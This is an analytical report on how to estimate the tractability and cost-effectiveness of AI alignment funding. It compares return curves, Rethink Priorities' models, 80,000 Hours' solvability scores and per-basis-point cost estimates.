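If success follows a logistic curve of known steepness, Yudkowsky can infer a shallow slope from a low probability. But he gave no evidence for that shape, and the inference also depends on how he measures effort. The curves in the table are logistic if each step along the horizontal axis is a doubling of effort. If each step is a dollar instead, the curve with *k* at 1 is steepest at the very start, so the first dollar raises the chance of success the most. The curve with *k* at 3 starts slowly and is steepest when the chance of success is 33%.

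Some evidence suggests that the first dollars spent on an individual research project add less to its chance of success than the dollars that follow. Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008) cite data on 4,274 lines of business in *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns*. In these data, the chance of obtaining any patent followed a clear S-shape as research spending rose.

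In one example of how success can depend on funding, a project with 10% of its full budget has a 0.6% chance of success, and one with 20% has a 3% chance. Increasing funding from 50% to 60% of the full budget raises the chance from 33% to 53%. A funder with only 60% of one full budget would therefore do better to back a single project than to split the money between two identical ones, which would each have an 8% chance.

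If alignment is like this, a low chance of success could be a reason for a very large increase in funding, even though a small increase would be nearly useless. But patents are an imperfect guide, because companies get many chances to win one, and the alignment field as a whole may already be past its slow start.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt modelled problems of unknown difficulty. In his model, each problem takes a fixed amount of work, and people solve it completely once they have done that much. The chance of success rises gradually with more work only because people don't know the required amount in advance.

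He had in mind problems so uncertain that no tenfold range of costs has more than about a 30% chance of containing the answer. As a rough approximation, he treated every doubling within the plausible range as equally likely to bring success. If *x* is the lowest plausible difficulty and *y* the highest, the chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is:

P(*z*) = log(*z* / *x*) / log(*y* / *x*)

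Suppose alignment could cost anything from $100 million to $1 trillion, and the chance of success is 25% at $1 billion and 75% at $100 billion. Each doubling between those amounts adds about 7.5 points, a pattern called logarithmic returns. Unlike on Yudkowsky's curve, a doubling adds as much at 25% as at 75%, but it costs 100 times as much at 75%, so each dollar adds only a hundredth as much to the chance of success.

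Failure also changes the estimate. If researchers have spent $1 billion and know they haven't succeeded, they can rule out the cheapest quarter of the possibilities, and the next doubling of spending has a 10% chance of success. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that people usually know more than this. For example, nobody expects another $100 to produce a working fusion reactor today. The approximation is also inaccurate if part of the job has a known cost, or if a slow but reliable method puts an upper limit on the difficulty. It assumes that the problem is solvable and that there is no deadline, and both assumptions are in doubt for alignment.

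In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt proposed a similar rule for whole fields. Spending on drug development in the United States grew exponentially while approvals of new drugs rose at a roughly constant rate, which fits logarithmic returns. The rule can fail early or late in a field's development, and one study he cites found that the number of leading contributors to young fields grew faster than logarithmically. That may be encouraging for alignment, although their number is only a loose measure of progress.

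Past data on medicine can show roughly how much extra research improves health. If research funding grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in total research resources adds about 0.6 months of healthy life expectancy. Alignment has no comparable record, because researchers don't agree on how to measure progress towards preventing an AI takeover.

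In the threshold model, if *k* is 1, the middle 80% of possible difficulties span a factor of 81. If *k* is 0.1, they span 19 powers of ten, which is far wider than anyone's real uncertainty about how much effort alignment will take. A curve that flat more likely means that extra effort makes no difference in most futures. *Success without dignity*, an essay that sketches how people might avoid an AI catastrophe, says that aligning roughly human-level AI could plausibly be trivial or "fiendishly hard".

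For instance, alignment might succeed regardless of extra effort in 25 futures out of 100, fail regardless in 65, and have an even chance in the other ten. The overall chance of success is then 30%. If doubling the effort doubles the odds in those ten futures, the chance of success in them rises substantially, from 50% to about 67%, but the overall chance rises only to 31.7%.

### Whether tractability varies much

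Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) uses logarithmic returns to argue that problems differ less in tractability than people suppose. Kwa defines tractability as the expected share of a problem solved by doubling the resources devoted to it, much as career advisers define solvability. His baseline is 10%.

A problem ten times less tractable than the baseline would need about ten doublings of resources, or a thousandfold increase, to make the same 10% of progress. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but important problems that tractable are rare. Progress per doubling should therefore fall between 1% and 100% for most problems.

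Kwa makes exceptions for problems that may be impossible, that have no plan of attack, or whose returns are far from logarithmic. Alignment could belong to any of these groups. One reader noted that Bensinger had described MIRI as seeing no promising angle of attack on the core problem. Another called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", an assumption for people who know little about a problem's structure. Early in the COVID pandemic, for example, doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million clearly would not have delivered a vaccine to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have.

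Even where the assumptions hold, a range spanning a factor of 100 is too wide to settle most of a funder's decision. The first four rows of the table, with gains from 1.5 to 16 points, all fall within Kwa's range, so a funder can't use his argument to tell whether *k* is 0.1 or 1. The last row falls outside the range because only 0.1 of a point is left to gain. Redefining the problem as removing that last 0.1% would bring the row back into the range, but the new problem would be a thousand times smaller.

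Lizka (2025), in *ITN 201*, warns about this kind of redefinition. ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness, which funders multiply together to compare causes. In her example, a plan would vaccinate 100 people. Adding 100,000 unreachable people in a war zone to the problem makes it about 1,000 times more important. If a funder assumes that tractability can fall by at most a factor of 100, the plan looks ten times better, although the money would still go to the same 100 people.

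A funder could make the same mistake by counting everything that might go wrong with AI as part of the alignment problem. Lizka doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero. If she is right, the probability of preventing catastrophe levels off below 100% as research increases, and a funder should credit technical research only with the part of the risk it can reduce.

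### From the odds to a priority

People often judge whether alignment is worth working on by how likely they think it is to succeed. Garriga-Alonso expects existing tools to be enough, and in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* he proposes turning to problems such as animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds and bioterrorism. He has also told researchers at Anthropic to keep going while "the rest of us should go do something else". That advice assumes that the probability of success rises steeply with effort up to the present level and barely rises beyond it. His evidence about well-behaved models supports a high probability of success, but it doesn't show that the gains level off at that point.

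*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. Other people kept urging him to work on the remaining 1% chance of failure. The writer thought these people should notice that their top priority had become "arguably 100x less important". Neither side says how much the extra work would reduce that 1% chance.

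The total amount at stake falls about a hundredfold if the chance of failure drops from 99% to 1%, but the value of extra work may fall much less. When *k* is 1, doubling the effort adds about one percentage point to a 1% chance of success and half a point to a 99% chance, so its value only halves.

Pessimists make the same jump but can reach nearly opposite conclusions. AE Studio cited its respondents' doubts about current research as a reason to fund more neglected approaches. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's chief executive wrote that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent extinction, and he expected policy and communications to become a higher priority for MIRI than research.

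MIRI also argued that governments seemed more likely to act after ChatGPT changed the public discussion. This concerns what extra policy work could achieve, but comparing it with research would also require an estimate of how much the same staff could add there. One critic expected MIRI to have little political influence and to discourage people from technical work, which would make the change of strategy harmful overall.

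### When the odds are enough

A probability of success close to 100% can justify leaving a problem alone. If the probability is already 99.9%, a grant can raise it by at most 0.1 percentage points, however strongly it responds to extra work. Even that gain may be worth funding if the grant is cheap enough and the stakes are human survival.

A probability of success close to zero doesn't rule out a large gain from a large increase in effort. It does limit how far the probability could fall if everyone now working on alignment stopped. If the probability is 1% with their work included, that work can't be adding more than one percentage point.

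If returns diminish from the first dollar, each unit of effort adds less than the one before, so doubling the total effort can at most double the chance of success. Someone sure of both diminishing returns and a 1% chance of success can therefore conclude that doubling the effort would add at most one percentage point. If returns follow an S-shaped curve, doubling the effort could add far more. The usual importance-tractability-neglectedness method suits diminishing returns. EA Forum's *ITN framework* describes an alternative by William MacAskill and colleagues that also covers constant or increasing returns.

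Estimates also differ in how much further effort they assume. Dalrymple's 5–8% risk of extinction, as reported by Transformer, assumes no further progress, so if he is right, all future alignment research can reduce that risk by at most 5–8 percentage points. The researchers in *AN 80*, a newsletter issue about AI safety being solved "by default", were instead counting on work that other people would do. If those people are already likely to do the work a grant would pay for, the grant matters only if it gets that work done before AGI and the work would otherwise have come too late.

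### Research that lowers the odds

Extra research can also make success less likely, which gives the curve a negative slope. For example, a technique for making models follow instructions might also make them more useful to companies racing to build AGI. In the simple race described earlier, where alignment takes 20 years on average and AGI takes eight, the chance of success is 28.6%. The table shows how that chance changes if a research programme speeds up alignment, AGI or both.

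| Alignment research | AI development | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | No change | 30.6% |
| 10% faster | 10% faster | 28.6% |
| 10% faster | 20% faster | 26.8% |

In the bottom row, the researchers make real progress on alignment but still leave the world worse off. Research that gives developers false confidence can also do harm, even if it doesn't speed up AI.

A reader of Kwa's post recalled Luke Muehlhauser, a grant-maker in AI governance, saying that nearly all the governance interventions he examined were as likely to do harm as good. The remark is second-hand and about governance, but the same uncertainty can affect technical work. A project with even odds of harm can still be worthwhile. If it is equally likely to add 0.3 of a point or subtract 0.1, its expected gain is 0.1 of a point, so a funder needs to estimate the size of each effect as well as its direction.

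The probability of success does limit how much a project can raise or lower it. At 99%, a project could in principle lower it by 99 percentage points but raise it by only one, and at 1% those limits are reversed. Yudkowsky rejects the idea that low odds justify trying almost anything, because he thinks desperate schemes are usually harmful and take resources from more realistic work. He also warns that people who make one convenient assumption, on the grounds that everyone is doomed otherwise, tend to go on to make others. If a plan depends on three such assumptions and each has an independent 20% chance of being true, there is only a 0.8% chance that the plan applies.

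## AI misalignment in Rethink Priorities' cost-effectiveness models

In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises donors, released its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a web tool for comparing causes as different as AI alignment and mosquito nets. The model accounts for how likely a project is to change anything and whether the change would help or do harm. It comes with example projects, including a small AI misalignment project and a "megaproject" costing billions of dollars. Users can replace the default values with their own.

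### What goes into the 2023 model

For a project meant to reduce existential risk, users enter the cost, the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, and the size of the effect. They also set the yearly risk of extinction in successive eras, the number of years to count, and the size of the future population. The model's results are in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000. One DALY is a lost year of healthy life.

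The models don't include the probability that alignment succeeds as an input. The closest input is the yearly extinction risk. A high risk over the next few decades makes a project look more cost-effective because there is more risk to reduce, but a high risk after that makes it look less cost-effective because the future it saves is shorter. If the later risk were 1% a year, humanity would last another 100 years on average, so counting 1,000 years of future value instead of 300 would add little.

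Since nobody knows the exact values, users enter ranges, and the model combines them by Monte Carlo sampling. It draws a random value from each range, simulates at random whether the project works and whether a catastrophe happens, and records the result. It does this 150,000 times and averages the results. In one run, the project might lower the risk by two percentage points when no catastrophe would have happened anyway, so it scores zero. In another, it might prevent extinction, and its score would then count everyone who lives over the next thousand years.

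### The numbers for the misalignment megaproject

Forum users who tried the tool reported that the megaproject costs $8–28 billion and has a 97.3% chance of no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that it is good and a 30% chance that it is bad. So the project has a 1.9% chance of doing good (0.027 × 0.70) and a 0.8% chance of doing harm (0.027 × 0.30). Harm raises the risk by 30% of the amount that a success would lower it. If a success lowers the risk by *s*, then:

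Expected reduction in risk = 0.0189 × *s* − 0.0081 × 0.3 × *s* = 0.0165 × *s*

The value of *s*, the reduction in risk from a successful project, is less certain. One commenter quoted a range of 0.001 to 0.05 (0.1 to 5 percentage points) from the tool but didn't name the project. The small misalignment project had a far lower range, 0.000001 to 0.000055, so the quoted range is probably for a megaproject. If a success reduces risk by one percentage point, the expected reduction is 0.0165 percentage points.

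Suppose preventing extinction saves ten billion years of life annually for 1,000 years, the model's default horizon. The expected gain is then 1.65 billion years of life. Dividing by $18 billion, the middle of the cost range, gives about 92 DALYs per $1,000. One user's run of the full model gave 154, which is close enough to suggest this simplified version has the main parts right.

The table shows how the 92 changes when one input changes and the others stay the same. The ranges for the size of a success and the cost are reported, and the other ranges are invented.

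| Input | Less favourable value | More favourable value | DALYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by a success | 0.1 points | 5 points | 9 to 458 |
| Chance of any effect | 1% | 10% | 34 to 339 |
| Cost | $28 billion | $8 billion | 59 to 206 |
| Chance that an effect is good | 50% | 90% | 53 to 131 |
| Size of harm compared with a success | Equal | Zero | 60 to 105 |
| Length of the future | 150 years | 1 million years | 14 to 92,000 |

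The length of the future matters most by a wide margin, and it would matter even more if the table included space settlement. Rethink Priorities found the same in the full model, where the value of reducing existential risk depended largely on the time until extinction and the speed of expansion into space. Neither is related to how tractable alignment is. For the reduction in risk alone, how much a success lowers risk matters most, followed by the chance of any effect.

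These defaults are far more pessimistic than Cook and Corlouer's model, in which raising the budget from $4 billion to $40 billion adds about one percentage point of success per billion. The megaproject removes about 0.0009 percentage points of risk per billion, roughly a thousand times less. Some alignment failures are survivable, but that can't explain most of the gap, which comes from very different guesses about how much spending helps.

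### When a few runs decide the answer

Of 150,000 simulated megaprojects, about 2,800 would succeed and 1,200 would do harm. If each success removes one percentage point of extinction risk, only about 28 runs would prevent an extinction and about four would cause one, so the average depends on around 32 runs.

That is tolerable if every extinction destroys about the same amount of value. But when users extend the future far enough for people to settle other star systems, the value at stake varies enormously between runs. Doubling the speed of expansion in every direction multiplies the volume settled by eight, so one harmful run with fast expansion can outweigh all the successes. The team found that the expected value of existential-risk projects swung between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 runs to the next, and stabilized only after billions of runs.

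The team chose simulation because it works with almost any model, however complicated. A commenter suggested calculating the chance of preventing extinction directly and using simulation only for the value of the future, which would remove much of the noise. The blogger Michael Dickens, who had helped build the model as a contractor, later wrote code for exact calculations in his spare time.

The model assumes that its inputs are unrelated, and better arithmetic wouldn't fix that. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity spreads fastest, the expected value of this work could be massively negative. Nobody has shown that such a link exists, but the model wouldn't account for it if it did.

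### Where the defaults came from

None of the misalignment defaults appears to be based on evidence about alignment research. The developers meant to use the best evidence and expert opinion but couldn't agree on the values. They told commenters that the defaults were team members' best guesses, that the process behind them "wasn't always principled or systematic", and that nobody should treat them as authoritative.

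One commenter thought $8 billion ought to buy much more than a 3% chance of success. A developer answered that alignment might be too hard to solve in the time available with any amount of money, or so easy that the money wouldn't be needed, and that even between those extremes, someone would have to get companies to adopt the solution. These are sensible reasons for a low estimate, but they support 10% about as well as 2.7%. The developer accepted that a somewhat higher chance of having an impact was plausible, along with a lower chance that the impact would be good.

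The same commenter later estimated that the project would cut existential risk by about 0.6% over the next century. Since the project had a 1.9% chance of success, success would have to remove nearly a third of all existential risk for that estimate to hold. Rethink Priorities had thought it implausible that any single project could remove a significant part of the risk from even one threat, so the 0.6% is probably too high.

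Other users found results that looked wrong. The megaproject was more likely to achieve nothing than the small project, although a larger project should be more likely to have some effect, good or bad. A developer agreed and said the team would probably update the examples. Another user noticed that a project against natural disasters came out about as cost-effective as the AI projects, and concluded that the defaults deserved very little trust. The reply was that much of the natural-disaster project's value came from preventing smaller, non-extinction disasters, which explains the result but doesn't show that the AI figures are right.

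One critic predicted that many people would use the defaults despite the warnings. The team called this a fair criticism and suggested offering several sets of defaults to reflect different views. That would be better for alignment, where a single compromise value can hide a thousandfold disagreement.

### What the model can't represent

The model counts extinction and smaller catastrophes, but not outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. Greenblatt estimates that about a quarter of AI takeovers would end in extinction. If that is right, the model leaves out the value of preventing permanent loss of control in the other three-quarters.

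The model also assumes that a project changes the risk for only a few decades. A commenter objected that an aligned superintelligence could keep risk low forever. The team suggested representing this by setting a very low risk after the next century and treating the project as a small boost to the discovery of such a system. This method can represent a project that brings safety a little sooner, but not one that determines whether humanity ever reaches it.

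Another critic, who expected the future to contain far more than biological humans, thought the model undervalued work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10²⁰. The developers agreed that it underestimated the far future but noted that users could enter much larger populations. They also argued that the exact value mattered little to their main purpose, which was to show how risky such projects are. Anyone who expects a vast future will calculate an enormous value for almost any reduction in extinction risk, so the remaining disagreement is about whether to accept a tiny chance of achieving that reduction.

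The tool has a separate module for research projects, with inputs for the chance of finding an improvement and the chance that funders act on it, but that module covers only global health and animal welfare. The tool treats alignment research as a general risk-reduction project, with no stages for making a discovery, testing it and getting developers to use it.

The tool's misalignment examples don't give technical and governance work separate parameters. The developer's defence of the 2.7% covered both the difficulty of the science and the politics of adoption. With separate inputs, a user might reach 2.7% from a 10% chance that the money produces a usable method and a 27% chance that companies adopt it. A donor using the single 2.7% can't see that doubling the chance of adoption would double the value of the technical work.

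### Twelve projects and the dislike of achieving nothing

Many donors would hesitate to spend billions on a project that will almost certainly do nothing. In a companion report, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities examined how much this should matter by comparing 12 hypothetical $100 million projects. The projects concern existential risk in general, and she counted only people living in the next 120–180 years.

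She measured risk reductions in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). For eight billion people over 150 years, one basis point of extinction risk equals an expected loss of about 120 million years of life. A project that removes one basis point per $1 billion therefore averts about 120 DALYs per $1,000.

The last column of the table applies one of her formulas for a donor who mildly dislikes making no difference or doing harm. Its values are approximate because she published them as rounded logarithms.

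| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Basis points removed per $1 billion by a success | DALYs per $1,000 | After mild risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 13 | −8 |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 1–10 | 47 | −13 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 88 | −6 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 188 | 32 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1–10 | 200 | −40 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 1–10 | 374 | 63 |
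| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 844 | 100 |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 5–15 | 422 | −100 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 806 | −500 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50–150 | 8,525 | 1,300 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | 67,125 | 10,000 |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 500–1,000 | 6,320 | −3,200 |
| Anti-malaria nets | | | | 19 | 16 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | | | | 1,132 | 630 |

Projects 7 and 9 are almost equally good on average. But project 7 has about an 80% chance of helping, while project 9 has an 11% chance of helping and a 9% chance of doing harm. Under mild risk aversion, project 7 remains well ahead of malaria nets, and project 9 becomes much worse than doing nothing.

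Duffy judged projects 10 to 12 implausible after reviewing existential-risk researchers' estimates, so the projects' high scores should carry little weight. The figure for hens also depends on her organisation's estimates of how much animals can suffer, and falls to 73 if those estimates are lower.

A second formula for the same attitude gives project 7 a slightly negative value and leaves project 4 barely above zero. So even when a project will probably help, a donor's decision can depend on which formula they pick. Both formulas penalise a project unless it prevents a catastrophe, which almost no single grant will do.

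Duffy thought a donor might reasonably credit a project for lowering the probability of catastrophe instead. If the donor mildly dislikes uncertainty about that probability, all 12 projects still have positive value. If the dislike is stronger, the value turns negative for the four projects that have both a 20% chance of any effect and a 45% chance of backfiring. A donor who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, whoever causes or prevents them, will value existential-risk projects more highly relative to other causes.

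Her comparison also covers only one project at a time. A donor who supports 50 independent projects like number 9 could expect five or six to help and four or five to do harm, and so has little reason to fear that all the money will achieve nothing. The risk of doing harm remains, so it is especially worth investigating how likely an effect is to be good.

Duffy's chances of success are also far higher than those in the web tool. She gave projects costing $100 million a 20% or 90% chance of having some effect, and acknowledged that these were "pretty high". The tool gives the misalignment megaproject, which costs at least 80 times as much, a 2.7% chance. One user ran the megaproject under the tool's various attitudes to risk and got values ranging from −56 to 154 DALYs per $1,000.

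### The 2026 Cross-Cause Fund

In 2026 Rethink Priorities began using a newer model to distribute donations. Its Cross-Cause Fund pools money and divides it among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. The new model calculates the split based on an assumed budget of $200 million, whereas the 2023 team had called its tool inadequate for definitive comparisons between causes.

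For each fund, the team estimates how much good an extra dollar does now and how quickly that falls as the fund grows. The second estimate is an important addition, because the 2023 tool considered only the first. It draws on the judgement of the team, outside experts and the fund managers. Their judgement is probably the best source available for AI, but fund managers have an obvious interest in believing they could use more money well.

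The model then divides each fund's effects among six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and calculates them under eight attitudes to risk. To score a fund, it multiplies the effect in each period by the weight a donor gives that period, then adds the results. Suppose $1,000 to an AI fund does 20 units of good this century and a million units after 500 years, while an animal fund does 500 units, all of them soon. A donor who gives the distant future no weight prefers the animal fund, but one who gives it a weight of 0.1% prefers the AI fund, which then scores 1,020.

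For AI and other catastrophic risks, these far-future values depend on the "time of perils" hypothesis that existential risk is unusually high now but will fall if humanity survives this period. If so, even a temporary reduction in risk is very valuable. Duffy, who also worked on the new model, acknowledges that risk might never fall this way and would like to include other possibilities.

The team uses 14 worldviews, each combining moral beliefs with an attitude to risk and the future, so that no single assumption determines the results. Five of them, with 30% of the total weight, place no value on effects more than 100 years away. The model combines the worldviews in nine ways and averages the resulting recommendations.

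Donor Compass, a quiz based on the same model, lets people replace the team's views with their own and see how the split changes. In an advanced mode, they can enter several worldviews and give each a weight. Neither the quiz nor the fund charges a fee.

One reader doubted that 46% of the money should go to animal welfare when AI might soon transform the world and make today's projects pointless. The model already cuts the estimated effectiveness of all non-AI work by 40% to account for this. Marcus Davis, the organisation's chief executive, said he had reached that figure by informally asking several people, including some at AI companies, and adding his own judgement. He would like to replace it with a formal survey.

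But Davis reported that even a 90% cut to the estimated value of non-AI projects would send little more money to AI. Those projects would then keep 10% of their estimated value instead of 60%, which makes AI work look six times better by comparison. Davis attributed the small effect to diminishing returns, attitudes to risk and the way the model combines worldviews. So a sixfold error in the estimated value of AI work might hardly affect the split either. The split therefore depends more on the team's moral views and caution than on the tractability of alignment.

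Donors also can't use the split to choose between technical research and governance, because the model scores whole funds. A fund that supports both kinds of work gets one recommended share of the money, and its managers decide how to divide it. Rethink Priorities plans to add individual projects and is considering more funds, including the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

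## Tractability figures used by career advisers and other funders

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives tractability an explicit place in its method for choosing between causes, under the name "solvability". Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, created the first version of the method. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* estimates how much good an extra person or dollar does by splitting it into three factors. *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the method, writes them as fractions:

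- Scale = good done / share of the problem solved
- Solvability = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar.

In practice, solvability is the share of the remaining problem that people would expect to solve by doubling the direct effort on it. A score of 8 means that doubling would solve all of it, 6 means 10%, 4 means 1%, and 0 means 0.01%. Every two points represent a tenfold difference, so adding the scores for the three factors is equivalent to multiplying the factors themselves.

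Suppose, using invented inputs, that solving AI misalignment would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. That scores 16 for scale. A field with 1,000 full-time staff scores 6 for neglectedness, and if doubling it would solve 1% of the problem, solvability scores 4. The total is 26. Adding 1,000 people would then lower the risk by 0.1 of a percentage point, or 0.0001 of a point per person. 80,000 Hours advises against relying on absolute figures like this and uses the scores mainly to compare problems. It treats a gap of four points between two problems as reasonably good evidence and a gap of three or less as a close call.

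This method counts a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it, which suits alignment because success there may be all or nothing. If alignment has a 30% chance of success and doubling the effort would raise that to 46%, the extra work removes 16 of the 70 percentage points of failure risk, which counts as solving 23% of the problem. If doubling the effort would raise the chance only to 31.5%, it counts as solving about 2%.

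Because solvability is a share of what remains, an adviser scoring a nearly solved problem has to lower the scale score to match.

It is also hard to say how much effort already goes into alignment. AI companies train models to follow instructions because customers want that, and some of this work helps with safety. 80,000 Hours usually counts only people deliberately working on a problem, and gives a lower solvability score where others are already making most of the progress. An adviser who counts only a small field when scoring neglectedness therefore can't use a solvability estimate based on a much larger field. *Against neglectedness* argues that the method gives neglectedness too much weight.

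### What 80,000 Hours has said about AI

Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that 80,000 Hours ranked AI risk first of ten areas in 2016 and health in the developing world last. The two scores differed by more than six points, meaning that 80,000 Hours rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising. The organisation now says it doesn't believe problems differ by as much as its scores imply, partly because a very high score may be a mistake.

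The 2016 comparison combines all three factors, so it doesn't show how tractable the organisation thought AI risk was. 80,000 Hours has also changed its definition of solvability, which was once a qualitative score. Under the new definition, it suggested that doubling the resources spent on a problem might remove 10–100% of the damage if progress is easy, and an additional 1% if progress is slow.

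80,000 Hours has considered AI the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and its profile on the subject is titled *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. Readers can't infer a solvability score from this ranking, because a problem can rank first when the stakes are enormous even if extra work solves very little of it. The framework also scores problems rather than ways of working on them, so a single score for AI would combine technical research with governance.

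80,000 Hours says that scoring solvability is usually the hardest part. When progress needs new techniques, the organisation relies on judgement, ideally informed by a survey of experts. In none of the surveys described earlier were alignment researchers asked what doubling the effort would achieve.

### The last dollar

Funders more often ask what it costs to lower existential risk by one basis point, or 0.01 of a percentage point. The best-known answer comes from Open Philanthropy. The discussion under *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* explains that Open Philanthropy wants each year's grants to do more good per dollar than the project that will receive its last dollar, so an estimate for that last project gives it a minimum standard for the others.

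In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave an estimate of about $200 trillion per world saved. That is $20 billion per basis point (a ten-thousandth of a world). The estimate was for research to speed up the response to new pathogens, not AI risk. Cotra described it as conservative and thought that work on AI risk was more cost-effective at the time.

NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, says that people often confuse what a reduction in risk is worth with what it costs. He once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he could buy an excellent pair for under $500. Similarly, a commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* calculated that a government could justify spending up to $16.5 trillion to lower existential risk by one percentage point. That figure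 is based on the value of people's lives and would be the same even if nobody knew how to lower the risk.

Several figures in circulation contain no information about tractability. When somebody asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how many dollars people would trade for a basis point, one user answered $3.5 billion, based on the value of saving people alive today, and NunoSempere answered more than $70 billion.

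### One gut feeling in several places

Linchuan Zhang answered the same question with a range of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, based on his gut feeling about the available grants. In an unpublished document, Thomas Kwa, who argued that problems differ less in tractability than people think, worked backwards from Zhang's range to price other projects.

In her review of earlier work, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities cites Eli Lifland's calculation that preventing catastrophes costs $125 to $1,250 per life saved in the near term. With eight billion people alive, a basis point of extinction risk is 800,000 expected deaths, so Lifland's figures imply a cost of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, exactly Zhang's range. Lifland said he was using rough but commonly assumed reductions in risk, so the two estimates are probably the same guess in different units and shouldn't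 count as separate evidence.

Duffy relied on such estimates when she judged 50–150 basis points per $1 billion outside the range existential-risk researchers had given. If much of that range comes from a few people's intuitions, a project with an estimated effect outside it could still be realistic.

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* takes its tractability figure from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on biosecurity. This is a weak analogy for AI, because vaccines and disease surveillance have a track record that alignment lacks.

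### A price for technical research

NunoSempere offers one of the few estimates for technical AI safety research alone. He wrote it several years before he published it in July 2026, for the charity evaluator SoGive. He divides what the whole field has cost by how much risk it has removed, using these ranges:

- The field has lowered existential risk by 0.01% to 2%.
- It employs 300 to 10,000 people.
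- Each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- They have worked in it for an average of three to seven years.

For example, 3,000 people at $100,000 a year for five years would cost $1.5 billion. If they reduced risk by half a percentage point, or 50 basis points, each basis point would cost $30 million.

His full range is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with a median of about $27 million. The mean is about $94 billion, because the cost per basis point is enormous in simulations where the field achieved almost nothing. For a funder with a fixed budget, the relevant figure is the average reduction per dollar. That average is about 136 basis points (1.36 percentage points) per $1 billion, which is very optimistic.

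The headcount has some basis in data, since 80,000 Hours had counted the equivalent of 100 to 800 full-time workers in 2022. The reduction in risk, which matters most, is a guess. NunoSempere was sure the field had reduced risk by less than 5% and chose 2% as a reasonable upper limit. SoGive suspected that the reduction could be higher and that the field was smaller and its careers shorter, all of which would lower the cost per basis point of risk reduction. But it also thought staff might cost more.

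A more basic problem is that the calculation gives the average effect of past work, while a new grant funds additional work. The commenter who calculated the $16.5 trillion guessed that returns on existential-risk spending are 10–100 times lower after the first $1 billion. That would reduce NunoSempere's median of 37 basis points per $1 billion to between 0.4 and 3.7 basis points. The commenter does think MATS, the research training programme, is probably at least as cost-effective as the field's average, because it selects talented people.

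He also leaves out possible harm by the AI safety community, which was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He accepts that the community may have made things worse overall by drawing attention to powerful AI.

### The figures in one unit

The table converts the usable estimates to basis points of risk removed per $1 billion, by dividing $1 billion by the cost of one basis point and assuming constant returns. The third column applies these rates to doubling the field's spending for one year. It uses two invented inputs, a 10% risk from misaligned AI and current spending of $300 million a year. At 10 basis points per $1 billion, the extra $300 million removes three of the 1,000 basis points, or 0.3% of the risk.

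| Estimate | Basis points per $1 billion | Share of the risk removed by a doubling | What it covers | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 0.0003–0.9 | Up to 0.03% | Human extinction | Very rough estimate |
| Open Philanthropy's last dollar | 0.05 | 0.0015% | Pandemic research | Deliberately cautious model |
| Rethink Priorities' misalignment megaproject | 0.09 | 0.003% | AI misalignment, including adoption of safe methods | Team members' guesses |
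| Rethink Priorities, Duffy's projects 1–9 | 0.2–7 | 0.006–0.2% | All existential risk | Guesses, compared with earlier estimates |
| Zhang | 1–10 | 0.03–0.3% | All existential risk | Gut feeling about grants |
| NunoSempere | 0.8–556, median 37 | 0.02–17%, median 1% | Technical AI safety | Headcount and guesses |
| Cook and Corlouer | About 100 | 3% | Technical research and influence over developers | A curve the authors chose |

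The first row comes from AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016), which put the annual cost of reducing extinction risk by one basis point at $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion. The conversion assumes that one year of spending is enough to achieve that reduction. The megaproject's figure of 0.09 assumes that a success removes one percentage point of risk. Cook and Corlouer's figure is a gain in the discounted probability of success, which is larger than the fall in catastrophe risk if some failures are survivable.

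Even among the rows about AI, the highest figure is about 6,000 times the lowest. Part of that gap comes from comparing the average value of a small field's past work with the value of a new project costing billions. None of the figures is based on a measured change in the risk from misaligned AI.

These estimates differ enough to affect decisions. Duffy found that, counting only the next few generations, a project needs to remove about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion to be ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets. Rethink Priorities' megaproject falls well short of that, while NunoSempere's median is about 25 times higher.

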